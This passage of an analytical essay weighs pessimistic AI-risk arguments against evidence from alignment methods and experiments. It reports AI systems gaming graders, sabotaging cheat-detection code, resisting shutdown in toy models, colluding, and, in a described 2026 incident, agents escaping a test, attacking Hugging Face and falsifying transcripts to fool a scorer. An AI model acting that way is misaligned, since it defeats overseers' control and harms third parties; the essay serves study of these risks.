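Having only one critical try would be much less frightening if developers had a reliable alignment method. The pessimists object to each of the main prosaic methods, and to the hope of handing the remaining research to AI.

### Training on human feedback

This method usually scores answers with a reward model in place of the human raters, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely.

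Yudkowsky's most basic objection is that this process acts only on outputs. The diamond-making AI that secretly wanted digits of pi would have scored as well as an honest one. In the version of his list that MIRI hosts, he writes that nobody has a general way to put a particular property inside a network or to check that it is there. Harms, the MIRI researcher, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that an AI might come to want the raters' thumbs-up as an end in itself, and keep wanting it however much people objected.

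Raters also make mistakes, and Yudkowsky's point is that many of these are systematic. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each rater's score for an answer is off by a random 5 points or so, and that all raters also give confident-sounding answers 2 points too many. Averaging 10,000 ratings shrinks the random error to about

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.05\ \text{points},$$

but the 2 points remain. A model that learns the ratings perfectly will learn to sound confident.

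Better raters would not solve the problem entirely, because a powerful enough AI could get high scores by deceiving the raters or taking control of the scoring. Yudkowsky writes that nobody knows of a test on a webcam's picture that, if passed, would guarantee that the world is safe for the people outside the frame.

Good ratings probably go with bad goals more often when people can't follow what the AI is doing. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people could still understand models by reading what they did. Where that is true, raters can find and correct faults. He thinks the hard part begins when a model's work is too complex for people to judge.

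### Using AI to check AI

Researchers try to get past this limit with scalable oversight, in which AI models read long records and explain the problems they find, so that people can judge work they could not judge alone.

In a 2022 survey of other researchers' plans, Soares examined an ambitious version of this idea called eliciting latent knowledge. The plan is to train a second system alongside the main AI to report what the main AI knows, including whether it is considering deception. A third system would look for bad behaviour so that training could remove it.

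Soares asks what happens to the reporting system when the main AI takes its sharp left turn. He imagines scientists scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution. They learn to read the visual cortex and are doing well until one species invents language and starts thinking about topology, which their tools can't decode. If the reporting system falls behind in this way, it stops being useful. If it keeps up, it has also become a very capable mind, and the developers need some reason to believe its reports.

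Yudkowsky adds that AIs might collude. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks a design by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. But he says this works only if the checker can verify the commitment, which rules out AIs of about human intelligence. The example is therefore little evidence about whether AI checkers can help with the systems that come before superintelligence.

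The main defense of oversight is that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that this holds for many tasks people care about, including alignment research. Beren Millidge's argument about reward models rests on a similar idea. Yudkowsky answers that if people could not have come up with a plan themselves, it probably relies on facts they don't know. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold.

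But that person could switch the machine on and feel the air. People often check things by trying them, without understanding how they work, and this is a large part of why Leike's claim is plausible. Such testing is least useful for the plans that worry Yudkowsky, because people may not be able to undo the effects of trying out a superintelligence's plan.

### Reading a network's thoughts

Interpretability could avoid the problem of deceptive outputs by letting developers see what a model is thinking. The pessimists like this work more than most alignment research, and Soares endorses it wholeheartedly. But he thinks it would solve the central problem only under three conditions, and he doubts that each will be met. The tools would have to keep working on an AI's difficult concepts after the left turn, the AI's design would have to make it easy to aim at a chosen goal, and people would have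 to understand it well enough to do the aiming.

Yudkowsky worries that if developers train a model until a detector of bad thoughts stops going off, they will be training it partly to have better thoughts and partly to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all training runs produce a schemer, meaning a model that hides bad aims. The detector catches 90 percent of schemers and never accuses an honest model. If developers throw away every model it flags and start again, the chance that the one they keep is a schemer is

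$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

Suppose developers instead train the flagged models against the detector, and suppose this reforms half of them and teaches the other half to hide their scheming. About 27 percent of the resulting models are schemers, and the detector flags none of them. Developers therefore do better to use the detector as a test than as a training signal.

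Under the pessimists' assumptions, even the better policy fails, because a detector that is very valuable when training often produces good models is nearly useless when training almost never does. If 99.9 percent of runs produced schemers, a model that passed the test would still have about a 99 percent chance of being a schemer. Yudkowsky makes this point without numbers when he writes that discovering that a medium-strength system is planning to kill us doesn't tell us how to build a strong one that isn't.

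Hubinger is more hopeful about interpretability than about any method that relies on behaviour. He argues that a more capable model will be better at behaving well during a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test. He wants developers to watch for misalignment during training and use what they find to improve their methods. This risks a slow version of the problem Yudkowsky describes, because developers who keep changing their methods until the warnings stop are also selecting for models that don't trigger them, whether or not those models are aligned.

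### Letting AI do the research

Many people at AI companies hope to develop alignment methods as far as they can and then have AI systems solve the rest. This plan needs AI to become good enough at alignment research before it reaches *d*, the level of ability in Yudkowsky's strategic argument at which a misaligned AI could kill everyone. The pessimists expect that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. Harms told 80,000 Hours that building a powerful machine and then using it to align itself is "very scary".

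Rohin Shah, who heads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thinks the problem is more ordinary, and that alignment researchers can see what is going wrong now, forecast what will go wrong over perhaps the next year, and fix it with fairly normal machine-learning research. He told Wiblin that this work looks very much like the research that makes models more capable, so an AI that greatly speeds up capabilities research should also speed up alignment research, provided companies spend the computing power on it. His argument is persuasive if alignment consists mostly of finding and fixing faults, but much less so if the field is missing some basic idea, as MIRI believes, because then nobody knows what to ask the AI to do or how to grade its work.

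Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people still have to work on the hard problems. They may have to solve some of these problems to make the AI researcher trustworthy, and they can't give it useful feedback on questions they have never studied. Automating the research may also take more time than a race between companies allows.

### Why call corrigibility "anti-natural"?

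Even if none of these methods gives an AI exactly the right goals, it would help if the AI let people correct it. Yudkowsky calls this property, corrigibility, "anti-natural" for an AI that reasons about how to bring about outcomes, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose an AI values delivering coffee at 10 and expects a 20 percent chance that someone will press its shutdown button first. If it places no value on being shut down, leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Disabling the button at a cost of 1 is worth 9, so it disables it. Its developers could make shutdown worth something to it, say *s*. If *s* is too low, the AI still disables the button, and if *s* is too high, it presses the button itself. When either kind of interference costs *c*, the AI leaves the button alone only if

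$$10 - 5c \;\le\; s \;\le\; 10 + 1.25c.$$

If interfering has a cost of 1, any *s* between 5 and 11.25 works, which is easy enough to get right. But a smarter AI will find ways to interfere at a lower cost. At a cost of 0.01, *s* has to be between 9.95 and about 10.01, and the developers have to adjust it whenever the value of the coffee changes. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that some reasons for resisting correction may appear only at high levels of intelligence.

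If *s* is exactly 10, the AI doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or mention that it is broken. And it would block the button for any tiny benefit, such as slightly better coffee. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the underlying difficulty, which is that we want an AI that refuses to spend resources either to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed. If the AI merely valued the two outcomes equally, a small bonus on either side would determine its choice. An AI that refused despite such a bonus would have what economists call incomplete preferences, meaning that it doesn't rank the two outcomes at all.

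The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the difficulty precise in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He starts from much the same toy problem as Soares and Fallenstein, and also requires the agent to pursue its other goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to manipulate the shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

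Like Soares, Yudkowsky expects trained restraints to disappear the way arithmetic mistakes do. He compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system addition while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. Yudkowsky and Soares left this obstacle out of their book for lack of space, but explain it in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* on the book's website. A companion post, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, offers it as an answer to people who ask where MIRI's high confidence comes from.

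One reply is that AIs need not be pure consequentialists, agents that choose actions only for their outcomes. Thornley's theorems cover agents that meet certain conditions, and he presents them as a guide to designing agents that avoid the trap. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah said he was slightly more optimistic because humans are "a bit muddle-headed" and not especially goal-directed. This is a reasonable point, since humans are the only general intelligences anyone has had long experience with. But companies have strong reasons to want AIs that are less muddled than people.

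A commenter on the companion post objected that MIRI had set the threshold for trouble far too low. According to the Arbital entry the commenter quotes, an AI will by default start looking for ways to prevent its shutdown once it realizes that it runs on a computer and can't act after the computer stops. The commenter said that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 already seemed to understand this, and asked whether anyone really expected it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement. Understanding that shutdown would stop it from acting isn't enough to make a model resist. A defender of the theory would say that such a model does not yet pursue outcomes consistently enough for the argument to apply, but this reply makes it harder to say when the argument will.

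The pessimists disagree about whether an AI can be made corrigible. Harms thinks earlier attempts were fragile because they added corrigibility to another goal, such as curing cancer, and that goal gave the AI reasons to resist correction. He proposes training an AI to want nothing except to keep its operators in charge. The AI would have no moral values of its own, so it would be safe only if its operators were. Harms calls the plan extremely dangerous, would much rather nobody built such a machine, and says that effectively nobody works on the idea full time. On a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, the researcher Jeremy Gillen doubted that the idea would help even a little.

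### Soares's survey of research plans

Soares wrote his survey to explain why he thinks almost nobody works on the central parts of alignment. It is mostly short dialogues with imagined versions of the researchers whose plans he discussed, and he warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them.

One plan is to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make an AI keep pursuing any chosen aim through the left turn, even one as simple as making diamonds. He considers truthfulness a much harder aim, because it depends on what the operators believe and which simplifications would mislead them. The researcher Eric Drexler proposes splitting AI into narrow services, none of which has goals for the future. Soares expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain a general intelligence,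 in which case the whole alignment problem remains.

Soares thinks several other plans depend on the unstated assumption that an AI gains all its ability from training. On that assumption, if every training step makes a model slightly more capable and slightly better behaved, enough steps will make it both capable and well behaved. He expects much of the gain in ability to come from elsewhere, as it did when humans developed culture. He says people who disagree are "assuming this hard problem away."

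He gives more credit to John Wentworth, who suspects that minds of all kinds share a common format for concepts. If researchers understood that format, they might be able to find a concept inside an alien mind and aim the mind at it. Soares doubts that this is true but says it would solve a large part of the problem if it were. He writes that a hundred fairly independent plans of this sort, with two hundred people working on them, might put the odds in humanity's favour. If each plan had a 2 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

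$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%,$$

compared with about 10 percent for five plans. With so few such plans under way, he expects "death by problem not assailed".

The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Soares judges nearly every plan by whether it would survive a sharp left turn. Someone who doubts that such a turn will happen could read the same list and conclude that the field is working on sensible problems. Soares recognizes this and invites doubters to explain why the problem isn't real. He says he had heard objections to its existence but no solutions.

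### Is misalignment the default?

Leading researchers at AI companies don't claim to have solved alignment. Hubinger, who adapted his essay from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned, and says he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus over a typical human to work out what the future should be like. But he doesn't think developers have yet run into the problems that might make alignment hard. He believes alignment could be about as difficult as the Apollo programme, on a scale devised by his colleague Chris Olah.

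In early 2024 he gave estimates for three ways in which training might produce a model with bad goals.

| Source of bad goals | Chance of a catastrophic problem, 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Training that brings out a bad persona | 10–15% | Seen so far only in easily detected forms |
| Heavy training on long real-world tasks | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested |

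He expects bad personas to become harder to detect as models get stronger. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training favours characters from science fiction, who tend to misbehave openly. A strong model can play a real superintelligence well, including one that hides its aims.

Hubinger worries most about training AIs on long tasks. Companies will want AIs that can, for example, run a business for years, and training on such work rewards gathering resources and influence. It may also produce an agent with consistent long-term goals, which would have a reason to behave well until training ended. Trainers who reward only results would then have nothing to correct. This is close to the pessimists' view, but Hubinger's estimates are much lower. Those he gave in 2024 for his three dangers would add up to only 35 to 50 percent even if the dangers never overlapped, though they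 leave out the separate problem of overseeing something smarter than its overseers.

Shah is more optimistic about the same danger. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, published the following June, he said that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify his career but that no argument has persuaded him to expect it by default. He agrees that trainers might accidentally teach an AI to deceive. But he expects companies to train on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, not a year, so he thinks the natural prediction is an AI that grabs whatever reward it can within that time. Wanting to take over the world, he argues, requires much longer-term goals. He grants that short-term cheating could generalize into something worse, but says we shouldn't assume it will.

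Shah and Hubinger therefore disagree mainly about how long the training tasks will become and what a model will learn from the shorter ones. Experience could settle both questions. Hubinger's point about commercial demand is a good reason to doubt that tasks will stay short.

Shah also expects people to foresee many of the problems and work on them, although he accepts that a cunning AI might wait until it could win. He gives little weight to the good behaviour of current models, because they are not yet the superhuman systems that worried him. He declined to take on Yudkowsky's whole case, which he called "a very deep worldview" that seems to produce a new reply to each objection. He has engaged with it elsewhere. He thinks it shows that bad goals are plausible, but he doesn't see how Yudkowsky gets from there to "extremely likely".

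Leike, who is now at Anthropic, is the most hopeful of the three. His January 2026 essay is titled *Alignment is not solved*, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". He had been unsure whether models would stay aligned as companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and he lists worrying behaviour in the early models trained this way.

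All three favour more of the kind of research the companies already do. One example is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately make misaligned to see which methods find or fix the fault. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) explains that the name comes from fruit flies and other species that biologists find easy to study. Yudkowsky accepts that producing problems early helps, but only if researchers correctly guess which problems are coming and their laboratory fixes still work on the real ones.

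### What became of agent foundations?

The pessimists once hoped that agent foundations would provide what these methods lack. In his 2022 survey, Soares wrote that a few theorists with MIRI's support, including Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, were among the people working on the hard problems. But he expected such work to take a century, at the previous decade's pace, to produce enough understanding to align a mind. He thought early breakthroughs might shorten that time, or that fifty people might succeed where three to six had not.

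In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it had made no effort to expand its Agent Foundations team, and that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team's researchers a new focus or hosting them as an independent group with its own funding, but the researchers left that June to continue on their own.

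Some people who shared MIRI's fears thought this was a mistake. One commenter on MIRI's announcement asked why an organization campaigning for a pause would drop the research a pause is supposed to make time for. Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still funded other alignment research but that its leaders no longer had enough hope in this programme to support it themselves. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

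A commenter on the strategy update argued that MIRI had given up too soon, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest existed, until Einstein suddenly solved the problem. It is a fair point that one group's failure doesn't prove the problem is out of reach, but a breakthrough like Einstein's is hard to plan on.

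According to a footnote in the update, Soares and Yudkowsky reach a more radical conclusion, that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would prefer that people first find ways to make humans smarter, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave the problem to those smarter humans.

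## Does the behaviour of recent AI systems bear the view out?

The pessimists have made a few forecasts about the AI that comes before superintelligence. In his 2022 essay on the sharp left turn, Soares predicted that AIs would get better on various measures of alignment, and that this would give people a false sense of security. AIs did get better, and today's chatbots follow instructions far more reliably than those of 2022. But his critics expected this too, so the improvement doesn't show who is right.

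An observation *E* favours one side only if that side had more reason to expect it. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{pessimists right} \mid E)}{P(\text{optimists right} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{pessimists right})}{P(\text{optimists right})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{pessimists right})}{P(E \mid \text{optimists right})}.$$

If a pessimist would have given polite chatbots a 90 percent chance and an optimist 99 percent, seeing them lowers the odds that the pessimist is right by only about 9 percent. Soares put no number on his forecast, so the two sides argue a good deal about what each should have expected.

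### Can anything count against the view?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, think the pessimists' theory can't be falsified. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they ask for testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, rather than for an unfriendly superintelligence itself, and find none in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and there are few reports of one plotting to kill everyone.

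Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its trainers kept adjusting it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that by this reasoning we should suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring cookies too. But we trust the coworker mainly because we know a great deal about people, and very few of them poison their colleagues. Nobody has a comparable record of how AIs behave when they could get away with doing harm. The real disagreement is therefore about how likely hidden bad goals were before we saw any friendly behaviour, and that behaviour can't settle it.

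A reader posting as S.K., who answered the Mechanize essay almost line by line, adds that no existing model could survive without people, so a model that wanted to get rid of us would gain nothing by trying. That would explain why we see no plots now, but it would also explain why we saw none in any model too weak to win, which is what Barnett and colleagues are complaining about.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence the pessimists do offer. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including an Anthropic model resorting to blackmail and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say all six are distinctly human, if unpleasant. S.K. replies that Grok needed only an employee's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that almost no human would respond to that instruction as Grok did. S.K.'s better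 example is GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post its messages on Reddit.

A commenter on the essay called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. This seems right, since the pessimists' argument requires an AI's goals to be wrong but not necessarily strange. But strange goals are harder to fix, because trainers can more easily look for faults they already know from people.

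Collier similarly charges in her review that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". She writes that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed people would design AIs by hand and expected an AI's values to change suddenly as it improved itself. The book reaches the same conclusion from a completely different premise, arguing that AIs will have alien values because companies grow them by a training process nobody understands. She also objects that the book cites Microsoft's hostile Sydney chatbot without mentioning that companies have largely fixed this kind of behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however people build it. But then the details of present systems shouldn't count in their favour either.

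The view does rule some things out. Soares wrote that a full superintelligence without a left turn would obviously change his mind, though too late to be useful. He never named the earlier levels of ability that might also change it, so nobody can say whether an AI that proves famous conjectures has passed one. Another commenter on the Mechanize essay objected that it is silly to dismiss a logical argument about future systems for lack of empirical evidence. That is a fair reason to take the argument seriously but a weaker reason for near-certainty, because people often make mistakes in long arguments and usually find them by checking the results.

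### Bad habits that spread

Some experiments do test a part of the theory, the claim that training gives AIs motives their trainers never intended.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, suggesting, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

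Pessimists can fairly say that nobody was trying to train a would-be tyrant. But the model took on the character of a villain common in human writing, and it did so only when the training examples implied bad intent. This fits Hubinger's worry about bad personas better than it fits the idea that models acquire alien goals. It also offers optimists some hope, since good conduct trained in a few areas might spread just as widely.

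Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked in November 2025 whether something similar could happen in a company's ordinary training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic that they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and also began to do things nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

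They then gave the model standard safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. The pessimists expect much the same of alignment training in general. The researchers also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment mostly went away. Optimists expect researchers to go on finding and fixing faults like this one. The pessimists don't deny that this works on weak models, so the remedy is little evidence for one side over the other.

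In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study what happens when agents can see each other cheat. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, and they could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

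Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of what each member had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

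Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated as well. Cheating could also carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

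These agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating whether they worked alone or in a team, so a company that tested them one at a time would have badly misjudged them. That supports the pessimists' warning about good records earned under narrow conditions. But the agents don't seem to have been pursuing a goal of their own. In their written reasoning, they often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying, as though it were permission. Vaid compares them to people, who break rules more readily when they see others break them and meet with approval. Barnett and colleagues could cite the result as another case of human drives.

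### Good behaviour that held up

Vaid's experiments also produced one of the more encouraging results for optimists. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. It can hardly have behaved well just because it was unable to cheat, since it had a working example to copy. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain why it didn't copy cheats when the other models did.

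The record is short, however. A model that cheated 3.5 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score, because

$$0.965^{84} \approx 0.05.$$

At that rate, a thousand agents would produce 35 cheats, and companies run agents by the thousand. Vaid also notes that in a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

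Ordinary precautions such as warnings also reduced cheating. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and made one agent in each network a cheater. After a few rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating if the honest ones kept silent, but only 12 percent if the honest ones posted warnings. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Cheating didn't spread at all on the second problem Vaid gave the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

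Soares allowed for good behaviour before the left turn, so none of this refutes him. It does count against a stronger form of pessimism, in which present training produces only superficial good behaviour that disappears under any new pressure. Opus 5.5 behaved well under a pressure that swayed nearly every other model, but the test was a coding exercise in which it had little to gain by cheating.

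### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an AI has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. It ran its models with weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use, to learn what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

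OpenAI let investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, study transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

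The agents were trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed were among these. They soon worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but they had read about the test online and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Most joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

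Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour. These agents treated security controls as obstacles to a passing score, much as MIRI's ball-pushing AI would treat its off switch. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Several gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others.

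The incident also bears on whether an AI's abilities can grow outside training. DeepMind's alignment team suggested in 2022 that they might if an AI wrote notes that built up over time. An agent normally loses what it has learned when its run ends, but the message board preserved it. The agent that started the board passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Pope had argued that human culture recovered learning that would otherwise have been lost, and that AI training has no such loss to recover. That may be true of a training run, but agents at work do lose learning that they can recover.

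Barnett and colleagues can also claim to have seen something like this coming. Eight months earlier, they named reward hacking among the most plausible risks from AI. They also predicted a long middle period in which AIs could resist control in some circumstances but not take over, just as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that period, they expected people to notice problems and correct them. OpenAI has since paused its largest planned training run and tightened its monitoring. But Barnett and colleagues mentioned reward hacking to contrast it with the disasters the pessimists fear, and the contrast looks weaker now that cheating on a test has led to a coordinated attack on another company.

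The agents' rashness supports the optimists' view. Yudkowsky's account predicts that a misaligned AI that understood its situation would behave well until it could win. These agents misbehaved while they were still easy to stop, and they left a written record. They went to some trouble to falsify their own transcripts, mostly to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

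Not all of them went along with it. Some read the message board, called what was happening unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Optimists will see this as a fault that known precautions nearly remove, while pessimists will object that the precautions restrain a model without changing what it is inclined to do, and that they have to work on every later model too.

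The investigators' accounts probably have the broad outline right, but their figures are less certain than they look. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although agents had been leaving unauthorized messages during training since May. The investigators also had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

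### How people changed their minds

One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, lists five things she had been wrong about beforehand. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately to steal answers, and had not expected so many agents, so much communication, or such willingness to help each other. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is referring to the agents' motives, not to how much more skill a takeover would need, and she expects that another jump of the same size could lead them to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. Commenters asked how an AI would get from there to power over the world. The later steps in her account, in which companies and governments come to depend on compromised systems, are much more speculative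 than the first.

Her more troubling point is that the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had been trying to, and that later ones may do so. A year without visible incidents would then be weak evidence of safety.

Cotra's surprise shows that even well-informed people did not expect the event. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted by Platformer, said that readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" in a LessWrong story. The post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes its writer's change of mind. The writer, who works for an AI safety organization, had a doom estimate of 5 to 15 percent and had laughed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape during a laboratory test. The writer now considers a serious loss of control the default outcome if society doesn't respond, but thinks society will probably be jolted off that path, and still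 expects the city they saw from a plane window to be there in fifty years.

A change of that size seems reasonable. The incident should matter a lot to anyone who thought AIs would never seek access or evade controls unless told to. It should matter much less to someone who already expected misbehaviour but, unlike the pessimists, thought people would catch and correct it, because people did catch it, although late.

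In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien looked back on the book on 16 September, a year after it appeared. They recall that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a national government. They then describe a summer in which AIs repeatedly got loose, including one at Anthropic that manipulated people. They also point out that the agents at OpenAI debated, pressured one another and chose leaders.

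In the book's story of Sable, as in these events, a company sets a new and persistent model to work on very hard problems, and it finds a way out. Sable, however, is a single AI that wins, while the real agents were a disorderly group that interfered with each other's work and pursued a high test score. Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss these differences because they never claimed to know the route to disaster, only the outcome. They compare this to predicting that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without knowing which moves he will make. But someone who can't predict Carlsen's moves also learns little about who will win from seeing one of them, so these events are weak evidence that the predicted outcome is right.

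## How much rests on distrust of companies and governments?

The pessimists' fifth belief is that companies and governments are not competent enough to cope. Soares relies on it more than many of his readers realize, because he regards alignment as a normal scientific problem that almost nobody is tackling properly. He thinks alignment might be somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or somewhat easier because people can observe a working mind from the inside. Researchers probably have to master the subject before they have spent much time with real general intelligences, which makes it harder, but he writes that this alone would not undermine his hope. The neglect does, and he expects most people to recognize it only when it is too late.

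When asked whether his outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties, Yudkowsky chose the technical ones and said that everyone would still die even if the social situation were vastly better. But his reason was partly a judgment about politics, that a few cooperating projects, or a few major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars, could not stop somebody else from building AGI.

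### The end of the 2022 list

The last points of Yudkowsky's list concern the people working on AI safety. He introduces them with the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, whose organizers expected a carefully chosen group to make significant progress in one summer on machines that use language and improve themselves. Failure normally corrects this kind of optimism, and the enthusiasts become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. If the first major failure kills everyone, there will be no veterans, so Yudkowsky wants researchers to adopt the veterans' attitude before anything has gone wrong.

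In point 38 he writes that AI safety mostly attracts people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field could not recognize real progress if someone made it. If so, more money would mostly pay for noise. He thinks the field lacks the ability to notice lethal problems without being argued into it, which he relates to "security mindset", a habit of looking for ways a system could fail. In points 39 and 41 he describes this ability as rare. He says that people can't gain it by reading his list, and that he wants people who could have written the list themselves.

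In point 40, he rejects hiring famous geniuses at $5 million apiece, because they proved themselves in fields with quick feedback on whether an answer is right and may do much worse without it. He has slightly more hope in promising to pay large sums for good work once it is done. In points 42 and 43, he argues that a world that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades ago. Its leading figures would be looking for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics, and half the people who went into string theory would have gone into alignment.

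In the version of the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky adds that AGI developers put less diligence into foreseeing failures than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, whose writer spent six years as a physicist at a firm that built things such as missile guidance systems, also faults OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI.

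These points describe real weaknesses, but they are hard to check. If hardly anyone can tell good alignment work from bad, outsiders have only Yudkowsky's word that the field is failing. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* defended researchers who had no plan for a pivotal act, arguing that many of them, like Christiano, expect gradual progress, which would make such an act unnecessary. And some companies now pay people to look for flaws in the company's own methods, as Anthropic does with Hubinger's stress-testing team.

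### What a competent project would need

Yudkowsky set out a more specific standard in November 2017, when an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, he grades projects on six requirements. The table gives his lowest grade, "token", and the grade he considers adequate.

| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
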